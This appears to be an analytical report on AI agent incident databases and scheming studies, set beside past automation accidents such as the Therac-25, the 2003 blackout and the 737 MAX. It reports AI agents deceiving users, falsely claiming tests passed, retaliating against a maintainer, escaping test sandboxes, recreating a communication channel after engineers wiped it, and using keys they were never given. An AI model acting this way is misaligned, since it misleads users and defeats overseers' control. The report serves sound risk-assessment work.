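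METR grades each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7, which was the agent in seven of the 44 incidents, ranks the incidents within each tier. Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR concluded that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all of them.

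That last finding is useful to anyone deciding how much to spend on monitoring, but the way the incidents were selected limits it. METR relied mainly on what companies chose to publish, and it warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Incidents that monitoring failed to catch are unlikely to be on the list.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, cast a wider net. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and were looking for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of an unwanted goal by an AI system, among conversations that people had shared online. Their method had four steps:

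1. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything borderline. That left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and gave it a score out of 9 for evidence of scheming. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
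4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

The 698 incidents include both scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction. Most of them (516) scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. A 5 means that the post has clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and that an innocent explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt. A minimum score of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 would have left 30.

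Scheming is hard to tell from malfunction. Suppose a user posts a screenshot in which a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, although it never ran them. The screenshot would look the same whether the agent was hiding a failure or had lost track of what it had done. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the model to treat unclear cases as ordinary errors. This keeps out many false alarms, but probably also excludes some real cases.

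They also checked the scoring on 52 posts. Two human experts agreed with each other fairly well (0.70, on the same kind of scale as MIT's), and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict slightly better (0.77). But the experts and the model were all judging the same posts and could not block the agent's route or rerun its task, so their agreement is only about how the behaviour looked.

A few cases are more convincing because the post itself contains something like a blocked-route test. In the only incident to score 8, an agent submitted code to a widely used software library. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like that.

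The finding that drew the most attention was a 4.9-fold rise in the incidents the researchers counted, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More talk about bad AI behaviour therefore can't easily explain the whole rise, but more people using agents might. Neither comparison measures how many tasks people gave to agents, and if that number grew fivefold, each task would have been no more likely than before to end in an incident.

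The same think tank now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with money from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), it also relies on users' posts on X. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the Observatory's totals as 158 cases in June 2026 and 306 in July. News reports described July as a record, but the earlier study had found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. The counting rules have probably changed, and the two sets of figures should not be combined into one trend until someone explains how. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the Observatory's caution that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems.

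### "Tens of thousands" of incidents at AI companies

In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported a much bigger number in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, shared the news the same day in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), using the word "toll", which people normally use for deaths and damage.

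The article is more careful. Its sources are anonymous, and the incidents come from both internal testing and real use. Some of the tests were deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. The count includes both failed and successful attempts to get round a safeguard, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. Marcus reasonably asked about the rest, but Mills's sources did not give a number.

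They did give part of a denominator, the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. The companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. That isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because some of the incidents happened in real use, and nobody has published how much real use there was. Even if all the incidents had happened in testing, the rate would depend on the number of runs. For example, 30,000 incidents would mean that models misbehaved in 10% of 300,000 runs, which would be alarming, but in 1% of three million.

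Mills also mentions Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. No model could complete the tasks in those tests without escaping, so the rate for ordinary work could be very different. Even so, this rate is more useful to an assessor than "tens of thousands", which is given without a denominator or stated conditions.

### Why the totals don't add up

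| Source | What counts as one | Total | How it gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A reported event, sometimes a single fake advert | Numbering has reached 1697 | Someone submits it and an editor accepts it |
| OECD | An event or hazard in the news | About 18,100 | Software finds the articles |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | An agent acting clearly against its user's intention | 44 | METR selects it |
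| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | A distinct event behind one or more posts on X | 698 | A user posts evidence and a model scores it 5 or more |
| Mills | A problematic step by a model, in a test or in real use | Tens of thousands | Companies or researchers investigate it |

Adding these totals would count some events several times and give others far too much weight. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, or as about 700 if each participating agent is counted separately. In spring 2026 the AI Incident Database (2026) added four separate records for apparently faked videos of Croatian public figures. All four videos dated from 2023 or 2024, so even a monthly count of new records can mislead, because it partly depends on when editors add old events.

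Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that incident databases built on news favour events that are novel, emotional or measurably harmful, and so miss many technical incidents with agents. They offer this as a reason to expect goal-directed failures to be undercounted, but I see no reason it shouldn't apply to mechanical failures too, since a script that empties the wrong folder is even less newsworthy.

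The counts depend just as much on what companies choose to disclose. Of METR's 24 public incidents, 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its own models, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking companies by these numbers would penalize the one that published the most. If a company has published no incidents, that is very weak evidence that it has had none.

The missing denominator affects every trend. A hypothetical company might record 20 incidents in a year when its agents perform one million tasks, and 60 the next year, when they perform six million. Its incidents would triple, but its rate would halve, from 20 per million tasks to 10. The count matters because customers suffer all 60 incidents, but only the rate shows whether the agents are becoming safer. The OECD offers one kind of denominator by reporting incidents as a share of all AI news. That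 share has fallen, but it could fall simply because newspapers ran more stories about AI investment.

Finally, the labels often presuppose whether a failure was goal-directed, which is what an assessor wants to find out. METR accepts only incidents in which an agent acted against its user's intention, so its list can't show what fraction of all agent failures were of that kind. The Observatory files its cases under "loss of control" whether the agent was pursuing a goal or had merely misread an instruction. The MIT labels are biased towards mechanical failure, because lack of capability or robustness covers any agent that "fails to perform reliably", and that describes almost any agent that did something its user didn't want. The ratio of METR's 44 incidents to the MIT classifier's 253 would therefore reflect how the two groups select and label incidents, rather than how common each kind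 of failure is.

### What ten quiet years can prove

If no AI system causes a catastrophe for ten years, however an assessor defines one, that is evidence that catastrophes are not very frequent. A short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Let *r* be the average number of catastrophes per year, and assume that it stays constant and that one catastrophe doesn't make another more or less likely. The probability of seeing none in ten years is then e^(−10*r*), where e is about 2.718. To find the highest rate that the quiet decade leaves reasonably plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve:

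e^(−10*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.3 per year.

If catastrophes occurred at a true rate of 0.3 a year, or about one every three years, a decade without one would happen only 5% of the time. An assessor who has seen none in ten years can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3 a year. This is an upper limit and shouldn't be used as an estimate. A rate of one per decade would still produce ten years without a catastrophe 37% of the time, and a rate of one per century 90% of the time, so the assessor can barely distinguish one per century from none. Lowering the limit to one per century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

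The invented company in the table of three risks has the same problem. It estimated a 1% yearly chance of an agent destroying its data and backups, but the table's ranking changes if the true chance is above 2%. Ten years without such a disaster would rule out only chances above about 26% a year, and the company would need almost 150 such years to rule out a 2% chance.

The evidence is weaker still because the rate is unlikely to be constant. If AI agents have had the access and skill to cause a catastrophe for only the last two of the ten years, the other eight are nearly irrelevant, and the upper limit on the rate rises to 1.5 a year. Pooling records from many organisations can help. A thousand companies that each go ten years without a disaster give 10,000 company-years, which would lower the limit to about 0.0003 per company per year. But if they all rely on the same model, one flaw could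 affect them all at once, so their records provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent company-years would.

A decade without a goal-directed catastrophe limits the estimated rate of such catastrophes as much as a decade without a mechanical one does, so the absence of both doesn't show which is more likely. An assessor who dismisses AI takeover because it has never happened should, by the same reasoning, dismiss a worldwide collapse of services that depend on one model, which has never happened either.

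### What the databases are good for

Incident catalogues are most valuable for showing that something happens outside a laboratory, which a single well-documented case can prove. Researchers had seen models deceive users in experiments, and critics reasonably wondered whether the artificial set-ups were responsible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues answered part of that criticism by finding similar behaviour in ordinary use, along with new behaviours for experimenters to test. Their sample is unrepresentative, but that doesn't matter much for showing that a behaviour occurs.

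Designers can also use incident databases to find out what has gone wrong with similar systems. A company about to connect an agent to its live database can search the reports for past deletions and check whether its own keys, backups and confirmation steps have the same weaknesses. It can decide to store its backups separately without knowing how common such deletions are. A sudden jump in reports can be an early warning too, if somebody investigates it before calling it a trend.

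Incident records would be more useful with better evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs of an agent's actions, along with documentation of the system and the tools it used, and give investigators access to them. They divide possible causes into those in the system's design and training, those in its surroundings, and those in how the agent understood and decided. One incident can have causes in all three groups, which avoids the forced choice in the MIT labels. Other databases could also usefully copy *AI Hacking Incidents*, a catalogue of 289 cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI. It grades the evidence for each attack as confirmed, strong or suspected, and warns on its front page that the counts cover what people noticed and wrote up.

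An assessor can usually estimate failure rates better from an organisation's own logs than from incident databases, because the logs show how many tasks were run. Disasters may be too rare to count even in logs, but the steps towards them might not be. Suppose a company finds that 200 times a year its agents use an access key they were never given, and that in one in 50 of these cases the key can delete live data. Testers estimate that one in 400 uses of such a key would end with both the data and the backups gone. The expected rate is then 200 × 1/50 × 1/400 = 0.01 disasters a year, or about one per century. The company can check the first two numbers every month, but the third is still partly a guess, and it will be too low if agents that go looking for keys are also more reckless in using them.

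## What do past accidents with industrial automation teach?

Investigators of older automation accidents could question engineers and read internal documents, so their reports often explain why nothing stopped a fault before it did harm. Entries in AI incident databases rarely explain this. Five of the older cases, all mechanical failures, involved a radiotherapy machine, a power grid, a stock-trading system, an airliner and factory robots. Together they caused hundreds of deaths and billions of dollars in losses.

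### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Hospitals installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of the six died of complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

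The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, because the equipment that made the X-rays and spread them evenly absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. Earlier machines had hardware interlocks, which physically kept the beam off if the turntable was in the wrong position. AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

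On 21 March 1986, a radiotherapy operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it didn't register her correction because she finished it within that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and a dose far below the one she had ordered. Messages like that were routine, so she pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The video link was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know that the patient was trying to get off the table. He had received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180, and he died five months later.

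AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. They also said they knew of no other overdoses, although AECL had investigated an apparent one in Ontario the previous summer. The hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later it fatally overdosed a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will.

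The January 1987 overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and zero meant no check was needed. The counter couldn't go above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. An operator happened to press a button at that moment, and his patient received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

The Therac-20, an older model that had interlocks, contained the same bug that killed the patients in Tyler. Students learning to use one at the University of Chicago made so many odd corrections that they sometimes blew its fuses three times a week, but nobody was hurt because the interlocks, which were separate circuits, kept the beam off. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a quality of the whole system in which software is used, and Leveson later built a method of hazard analysis on that idea.

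AECL had assessed the risks badly. Its 1983 analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. After the Ontario accident, AECL repaired a switch that it only suspected of causing the accident and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. Staff in Yakima later wrote that this claim had helped persuade them that their machine could not have burned an earlier patient.

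### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion and gives this sequence:

1. At 14:14, alarm software stalled in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The system had no function for notifying the operators that their alarms had stopped working.
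2. At 14:41, the server running the alarms failed. Its programs moved automatically to a backup, including the stalled one, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working.
3. From 15:05, three major power lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had failed to keep trimmed, and shut off. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators discounted the calls because their own outdated information showed nothing wrong.
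4. At 16:05:57, another major line became overloaded. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line after a short circuit, could not distinguish the overload from a short circuit and cut the line off, as designed.
5. The power shifted to other lines, and more relays disconnected those. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

The backup server failed through *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly independent parts fail together because they share a flaw. The last two steps were a *cascading failure*, in which one part's failure causes others to fail, so that the total harm far exceeds the first fault. At 15:05 the grid could still have survived losing any one of more than 800 components.

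The deaths are harder to see. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 more deaths than usual in New York City during the blackout, an increase of 28%. After a blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, Spain officially confirmed seven deaths, but *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* estimates that the country had 84 extra deaths on the following day and 83 on the day after that. Plausible values for both estimates range from the low twenties to about 145. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* suggests that most of the extra deaths had indirect causes, such as delays in emergency care. An assessor who counts only deaths with an obvious link to a failure could therefore miss nearly all the deaths it caused.

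### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an incomplete software update. The US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

The trouble began nine years earlier, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had filled each customer's order by sending many smaller ones, and it stopped when a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, and didn't retest it. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and gave it the same on-switch. A technician copied the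 new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which switched on Power Peg there too.

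Knight had received warnings. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't generally read messages of that type. The previous October, a different error had cost the company nearly $7.5 million, and Knight had fixed the system involved without asking whether others could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the trading loss. Knight had failed to prevent the accident even though it already had a much stronger financial reason to do so.

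### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the plane handle like the older aircraft. MCAS tilted the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

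On 29 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. The reading caused MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. That crew, which had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the motor that MCAS used and landed safely. Their written report left out much of what the next crew needed to know.

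US regulators then estimated that, without a repair, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. They let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The pilots followed Boeing's new advice and cut the power to the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

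The US House of Representatives' transport committee found that Boeing had expected pilots to react to a false activation within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

MCAS only repeated one movement in response to one reading, though it could look goal-directed because it resumed after every correction. When the first crew blocked that movement, MCAS had no other way to push the nose down.

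### Industrial robots

Fatal robot accidents usually kill one person and attract little attention. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, or about 1.6 a year. Of these deaths, 34 involved stationary robots, 32 involved a robot striking a worker, and 24 happened during maintenance, according to a summary in *Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023).

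The chain of causes behind an accident can be very short. A fence keeps people away from a working robot, but somebody has to go inside to repair it. If the robot still has power, it may make its next programmed movement with that person in the way. An unfenced mobile robot can also hit people who step in to fix a problem. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* describes an incident in Washington state in which a driverless forklift struck workers dealing with a piece of plastic that had interfered with it.

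Carr considers this a good safety record. A rate of 1.6 deaths a year is small for a country the size of the United States, but proving the record is good would require knowing how many hours people spend near robots. The count is also uncertain. Researchers at NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, had earlier reported 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more over a shorter period.

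Evidence from after 2017 is patchier. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that injury records have no standard code for robots, which makes it hard to tell how often the newer types hurt people. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* found 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, but it counts injuries, so its total can't extend the American one. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, which analyses reports of severe injuries in the United States, calls for more detailed accident descriptions.

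### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have disasters however well people run them. He wrote the book after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way that baffled the operators.

Perrow classified systems by two properties. A system has *complex interactions* if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It has *tight coupling* if each step follows quickly from the last, in a fixed order and with little slack, leaving people no time to recover from a mistake. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait a few days, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow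 called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. In the 2003 blackout, for example, each relay protected its own line, but together the relays spread the outage. He also saw a dilemma in managing these systems, because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while their tight coupling requires people who follow central instructions exactly.

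Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. These included air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where very young crews launch and land jets on a short, moving runway. The researchers credited the crews' record to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor could halt a landing, and officers praised people who reported their own mistakes.

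Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of American nuclear weapons. None of the weapons had ever produced an accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to support high reliability theory. But Sagan found a long series of close calls, including some that safety measures had helped to cause, and he concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better.

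The automation cases support Perrow's view that people have little time to act once things go wrong, but they also show that people had plenty of time before that.

| Case | Time between an early warning and the disaster | How long the disaster took |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, first Tyler overdose | Nine months after the first known overdose | Less than a second for each dose |
| 2003 blackout | 1 hour 52 minutes after the alarms failed | About seven minutes |
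| Knight Capital | 89 minutes after the first e-mail | 45 minutes |
| 737 MAX, second crash | More than four months after the first crash | About six minutes |

With that much warning, these accidents were hardly inevitable. The Task Force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the update could have averted Knight's loss. Perrow could answer that every accident has a weak link that is obvious in hindsight, and that if an organisation repairs it, another will cause an accident. Leveson and Turner partly agree, since they expect there will always be another bug. For an assessor, the most useful reading is that people can prevent most individual chains of failure but can't count on preventing all of them, so somebody also has to limit the damage from any they miss.

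The practices described in the high-reliability research are also expensive. The Navy can afford to practise all day, and its crews repeat much the same operations thousands of times. In 2003 the American electricity industry was following voluntary reliability standards that it had written itself, and companies had become less willing to pay for reliability that brought in no revenue. An organization that copied a carrier's habits without its training budget would probably achieve much less.

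### The ironies of automation

Many automated systems rely on a person to take over when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why this safeguard is weak. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then expect those same people to notice when the automation fails and do the task themselves. But people lose skills they rarely use, and they can't watch a screen attentively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

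Automation also tends to hand control to the operator at the worst moment. It deals with the easy problems, and it can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The operator then takes over a system already in trouble, with little recent practice and no time to work out what has happened. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training.

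Human operators are a poor backup if most of their information comes from the system that has failed. The Therac-25's beam overwhelmed its radiation detectors, which then indicated a low dose, so better training would have helped its operators only so much. FirstEnergy's operators had clues that their alarms had failed, including the lack of any new ones, but they were not notified of the failure and took the silence to mean that all was well. The Therac-25's operators had also learned to ignore its malfunctions. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible.

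People sometimes step in successfully. On 2 July 1996, a power line in Idaho sagged into a tree and started a blackout that affected 2 million people across the western United States and beyond. Similar conditions returned the next day, but an operator deliberately cut off power to some customers and contained the problem. Seeing the same failure a day earlier probably helped, because it provided the recent practice that Bainbridge thought operators usually lack.

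Companies that ask staff to approve an AI agent's actions face the same difficulty. Suppose a reviewer approves 300 requests a day and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. The reviewer will see a dangerous one about once every seven working weeks, after thousands of harmless requests that looked much like it.

### What carries over to AI

The recent AI incidents have a lot in common with these older accidents. PocketOS kept its backups in the same volume as its live data, so they were no more independent than FirstEnergy's second server. A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but that warning, like Knight's e-mails, did little good. Uber's engineers switched off an emergency brake partly to impress a new chief executive, and Boeing kept quiet about MCAS partly to save airlines the cost of training. Tight coupling is also a problem with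 AI, because an agent with access to live systems can do things in seconds that its supervisors would need minutes to understand.

Failure rates carry over less well. Engineers can estimate how often a switch will wear out by testing thousands of them, but software doesn't wear out, and its failures depend on how people use it. The machine in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident, then overdosed two within three weeks because the operator had become quick at correcting mistakes. AECL later assigned a single failure rate to every kind of software error, which Leveson and Turner likened to using the same rate for every possible failure of a car. An assessor who assigned a single rate to every kind of AI agent failure would repeat AECL's mistake, with even less reason to expect the rate to stay constant.

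Investigators of the older accidents also had a fixed design to study. Once Hager could type fast enough, he could make the Therac-25 fail at will. An AI model can respond differently each time it gets the same request, and its developer may replace it within months, so a clean record with last year's model is weaker evidence about this year's model.

The biggest difference is that the older machines did not look for ways around a fix. After the Tyler accidents, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor up and tape the switch open. This was a crude way to block one sequence of keystrokes, but the machine could not find another on its own. The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, set up a new message board after engineers wiped the old one.

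Some industrial safeguards work whatever the cause of the failure. AECL eventually had to add a circuit to the Therac-25, separate from the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse above a safe level. A similar limit on an AI agent, such as a bank refusing any transfer above $1,000, could stop both a typing error and a deliberate attempt to move too much money. But an agent might split the payment into smaller ones or try to get the limit changed, and a faulty script would do neither unless somebody had programmed it to.

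These differences also limit what we can infer from past accidents. Industrial machines of the 1980s had almost no ability to search for a way around an obstacle, so the fact that they caused no goal-directed disasters is no evidence that AI will rarely cause them.

### Size, frequency and prevention

The severity of the harm had little to do with the size of the fault. In one case a technician missed one server, and in another a counter was only one byte long. The same bug killed two people in the Therac-25 but blew fuses in the Therac-20. To estimate how bad a mechanical failure could be, an assessor should therefore ask what the faulty part can affect and how quickly an independent safeguard would stop it. Past mechanical failures have killed hundreds of people and cost billions of dollars, but those losses don't set an upper limit.

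The cases provide much less evidence about frequency. Only the robot deaths come from an attempt to count every case, and even there two counts differ by half. Reporting was also poor when the Therac-25 was in use. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the medical regulator heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

The evidence on prevention favours independent limits over repairs to individual faults. In August 1996, another blackout cut off over 28,000 megawatts of demand in the western United States. According to the Task Force, an automatic scheme for shutting down part of the grid in a controlled way would have kept the loss below 7,200 megawatts, but it was out of service. By contrast, AECL fixed a switch and Knight fixed its test-data system, and both then had a bigger accident from a different cause. The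 electricity industry had no effective way to check that companies followed the recommendations from earlier blackouts, and trees touching power lines had already contributed to several of them.

However, famous disasters are a biased sample, because people study them for how badly they ended. All the major cases here include an ignored warning, which makes ignoring warnings look extremely dangerous, but most organisations ignore some warnings, and most of those never have a disaster. Suppose ten of 1,000 companies have a disaster, and nine of those ten had ignored a warning. If 300 of the 1,000 ignore warnings, 3% of them have a disaster, compared with about 0.14% of the rest, so heeding warnings matters a great deal. If 900 ignore warnings, the rate is 1% in both groups, so ignoring them makes no difference. Someone who studies only the ten disasters can't tell which of these is true.

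The bias also makes a typical failure look larger than it is, because people rarely write about an update that reached seven of eight servers and did no damage. An assessor can partly correct for this by looking for similar faults that ended harmlessly, such as the blown fuses in Chicago and the Idaho line failure that an operator contained on 3 July 1996. Comparing these with the disasters shows which safeguard prevented serious damage, and a company's own near misses can provide many more such comparisons than published histories.

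## How bad could each kind of failure get?

A mechanical failure can only damage what it reaches, so the worst ones happen when many things fail together. Engineers protect against single failures by adding safeguards. This works very well if the safeguards fail independently, but a fairly small weakness that they share can undo most of the benefit.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a hospital's drug-dosing software has three safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time, and a patient gets a dangerous dose only if all three fail. If they fail independently, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a bad update. The shared cause occurs 0.1% of the time, and each safeguard fails by itself about 0.9% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then roughly 0.001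 + 0.009³, or about one in a thousand.

Nearly all of that remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A fourth safeguard that takes the same updates would barely reduce it, while one with nothing in common with the others would cut it to about one in 100,000. The risk estimate is almost proportional to the fraction of failures with a shared cause, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare.

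The hypothetical company with $100,000 to spend ignored this problem when it assumed that a second model supplier would cut its yearly chance of a total breakdown from 10% to 1%. That is right only if the two suppliers never fail for the same reason. If a tenth of breakdowns have a shared cause, the chance falls to about 1.8%, and the second supplier saves $246,000 a year instead of $270,000. It would remain the best use of the money until about two-thirds of breakdowns had a shared cause.

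Shared causes also make the worst day worse without changing the average. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of an outage on a given day, about ten have one on an average day, and more than 30 almost never do on the same day. If they all rely on one supplier that fails on 1% of days, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 fail together on one day in 100. The second pattern has a *heavier tail*, meaning that extreme losses are more likely. Each loss is also harder to absorb, because no company can get help from another that is still running.

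### Three outages

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the Flash Crash. According to a joint report by two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, it began when a fund company's program started selling about $4.1 billion of stock-market futures. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

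Investors briefly lost about $1 trillion, and a few shares traded for a cent. At 14:45 the futures exchange's automatic brake paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. None of the programs was aiming for a crash. (US authorities later prosecuted a London trader, Navinder Sarao, for placing fake orders that they said had contributed, so misuse played a part too.)

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which is meant to protect computers, disabled about 8.5 million of them, according to Microsoft. The update required the software to check 21 values, but the program supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing value crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand because they couldn't start up to download a fix. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated that the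 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

Redundancy contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025. Amazon ran three copies of a program that kept the internet address of an important database service up to date. One copy ran late and replaced a new address plan with an old one, just as another copy was deleting old plans. This left the service with no address. Engineers restored it in under three hours, but systems that relied on it had built up backlogs, and full recovery took about 14 hours. The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks, among many others.

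As in the older automation accidents, the losses depended more on how many systems shared the first fault and how quickly people could undo the damage than on the size of the fault. Trading recovered quickly because an independent safeguard halted it and prices can rise again, whereas an airline can't go back and operate a day of cancelled flights.

Mechanical failures can do far more damage in systems that control weapons. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved more missiles. The fault was entirely mechanical, and the nuclear war it might have started could have killed hundreds of millions of people. An assessor therefore needs to check what a system is connected to before assuming that its mechanical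 failures would do limited damage.

### Different models, same mistakes

Companies often ask a second AI model to check the first, on the assumption that different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger dataset, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

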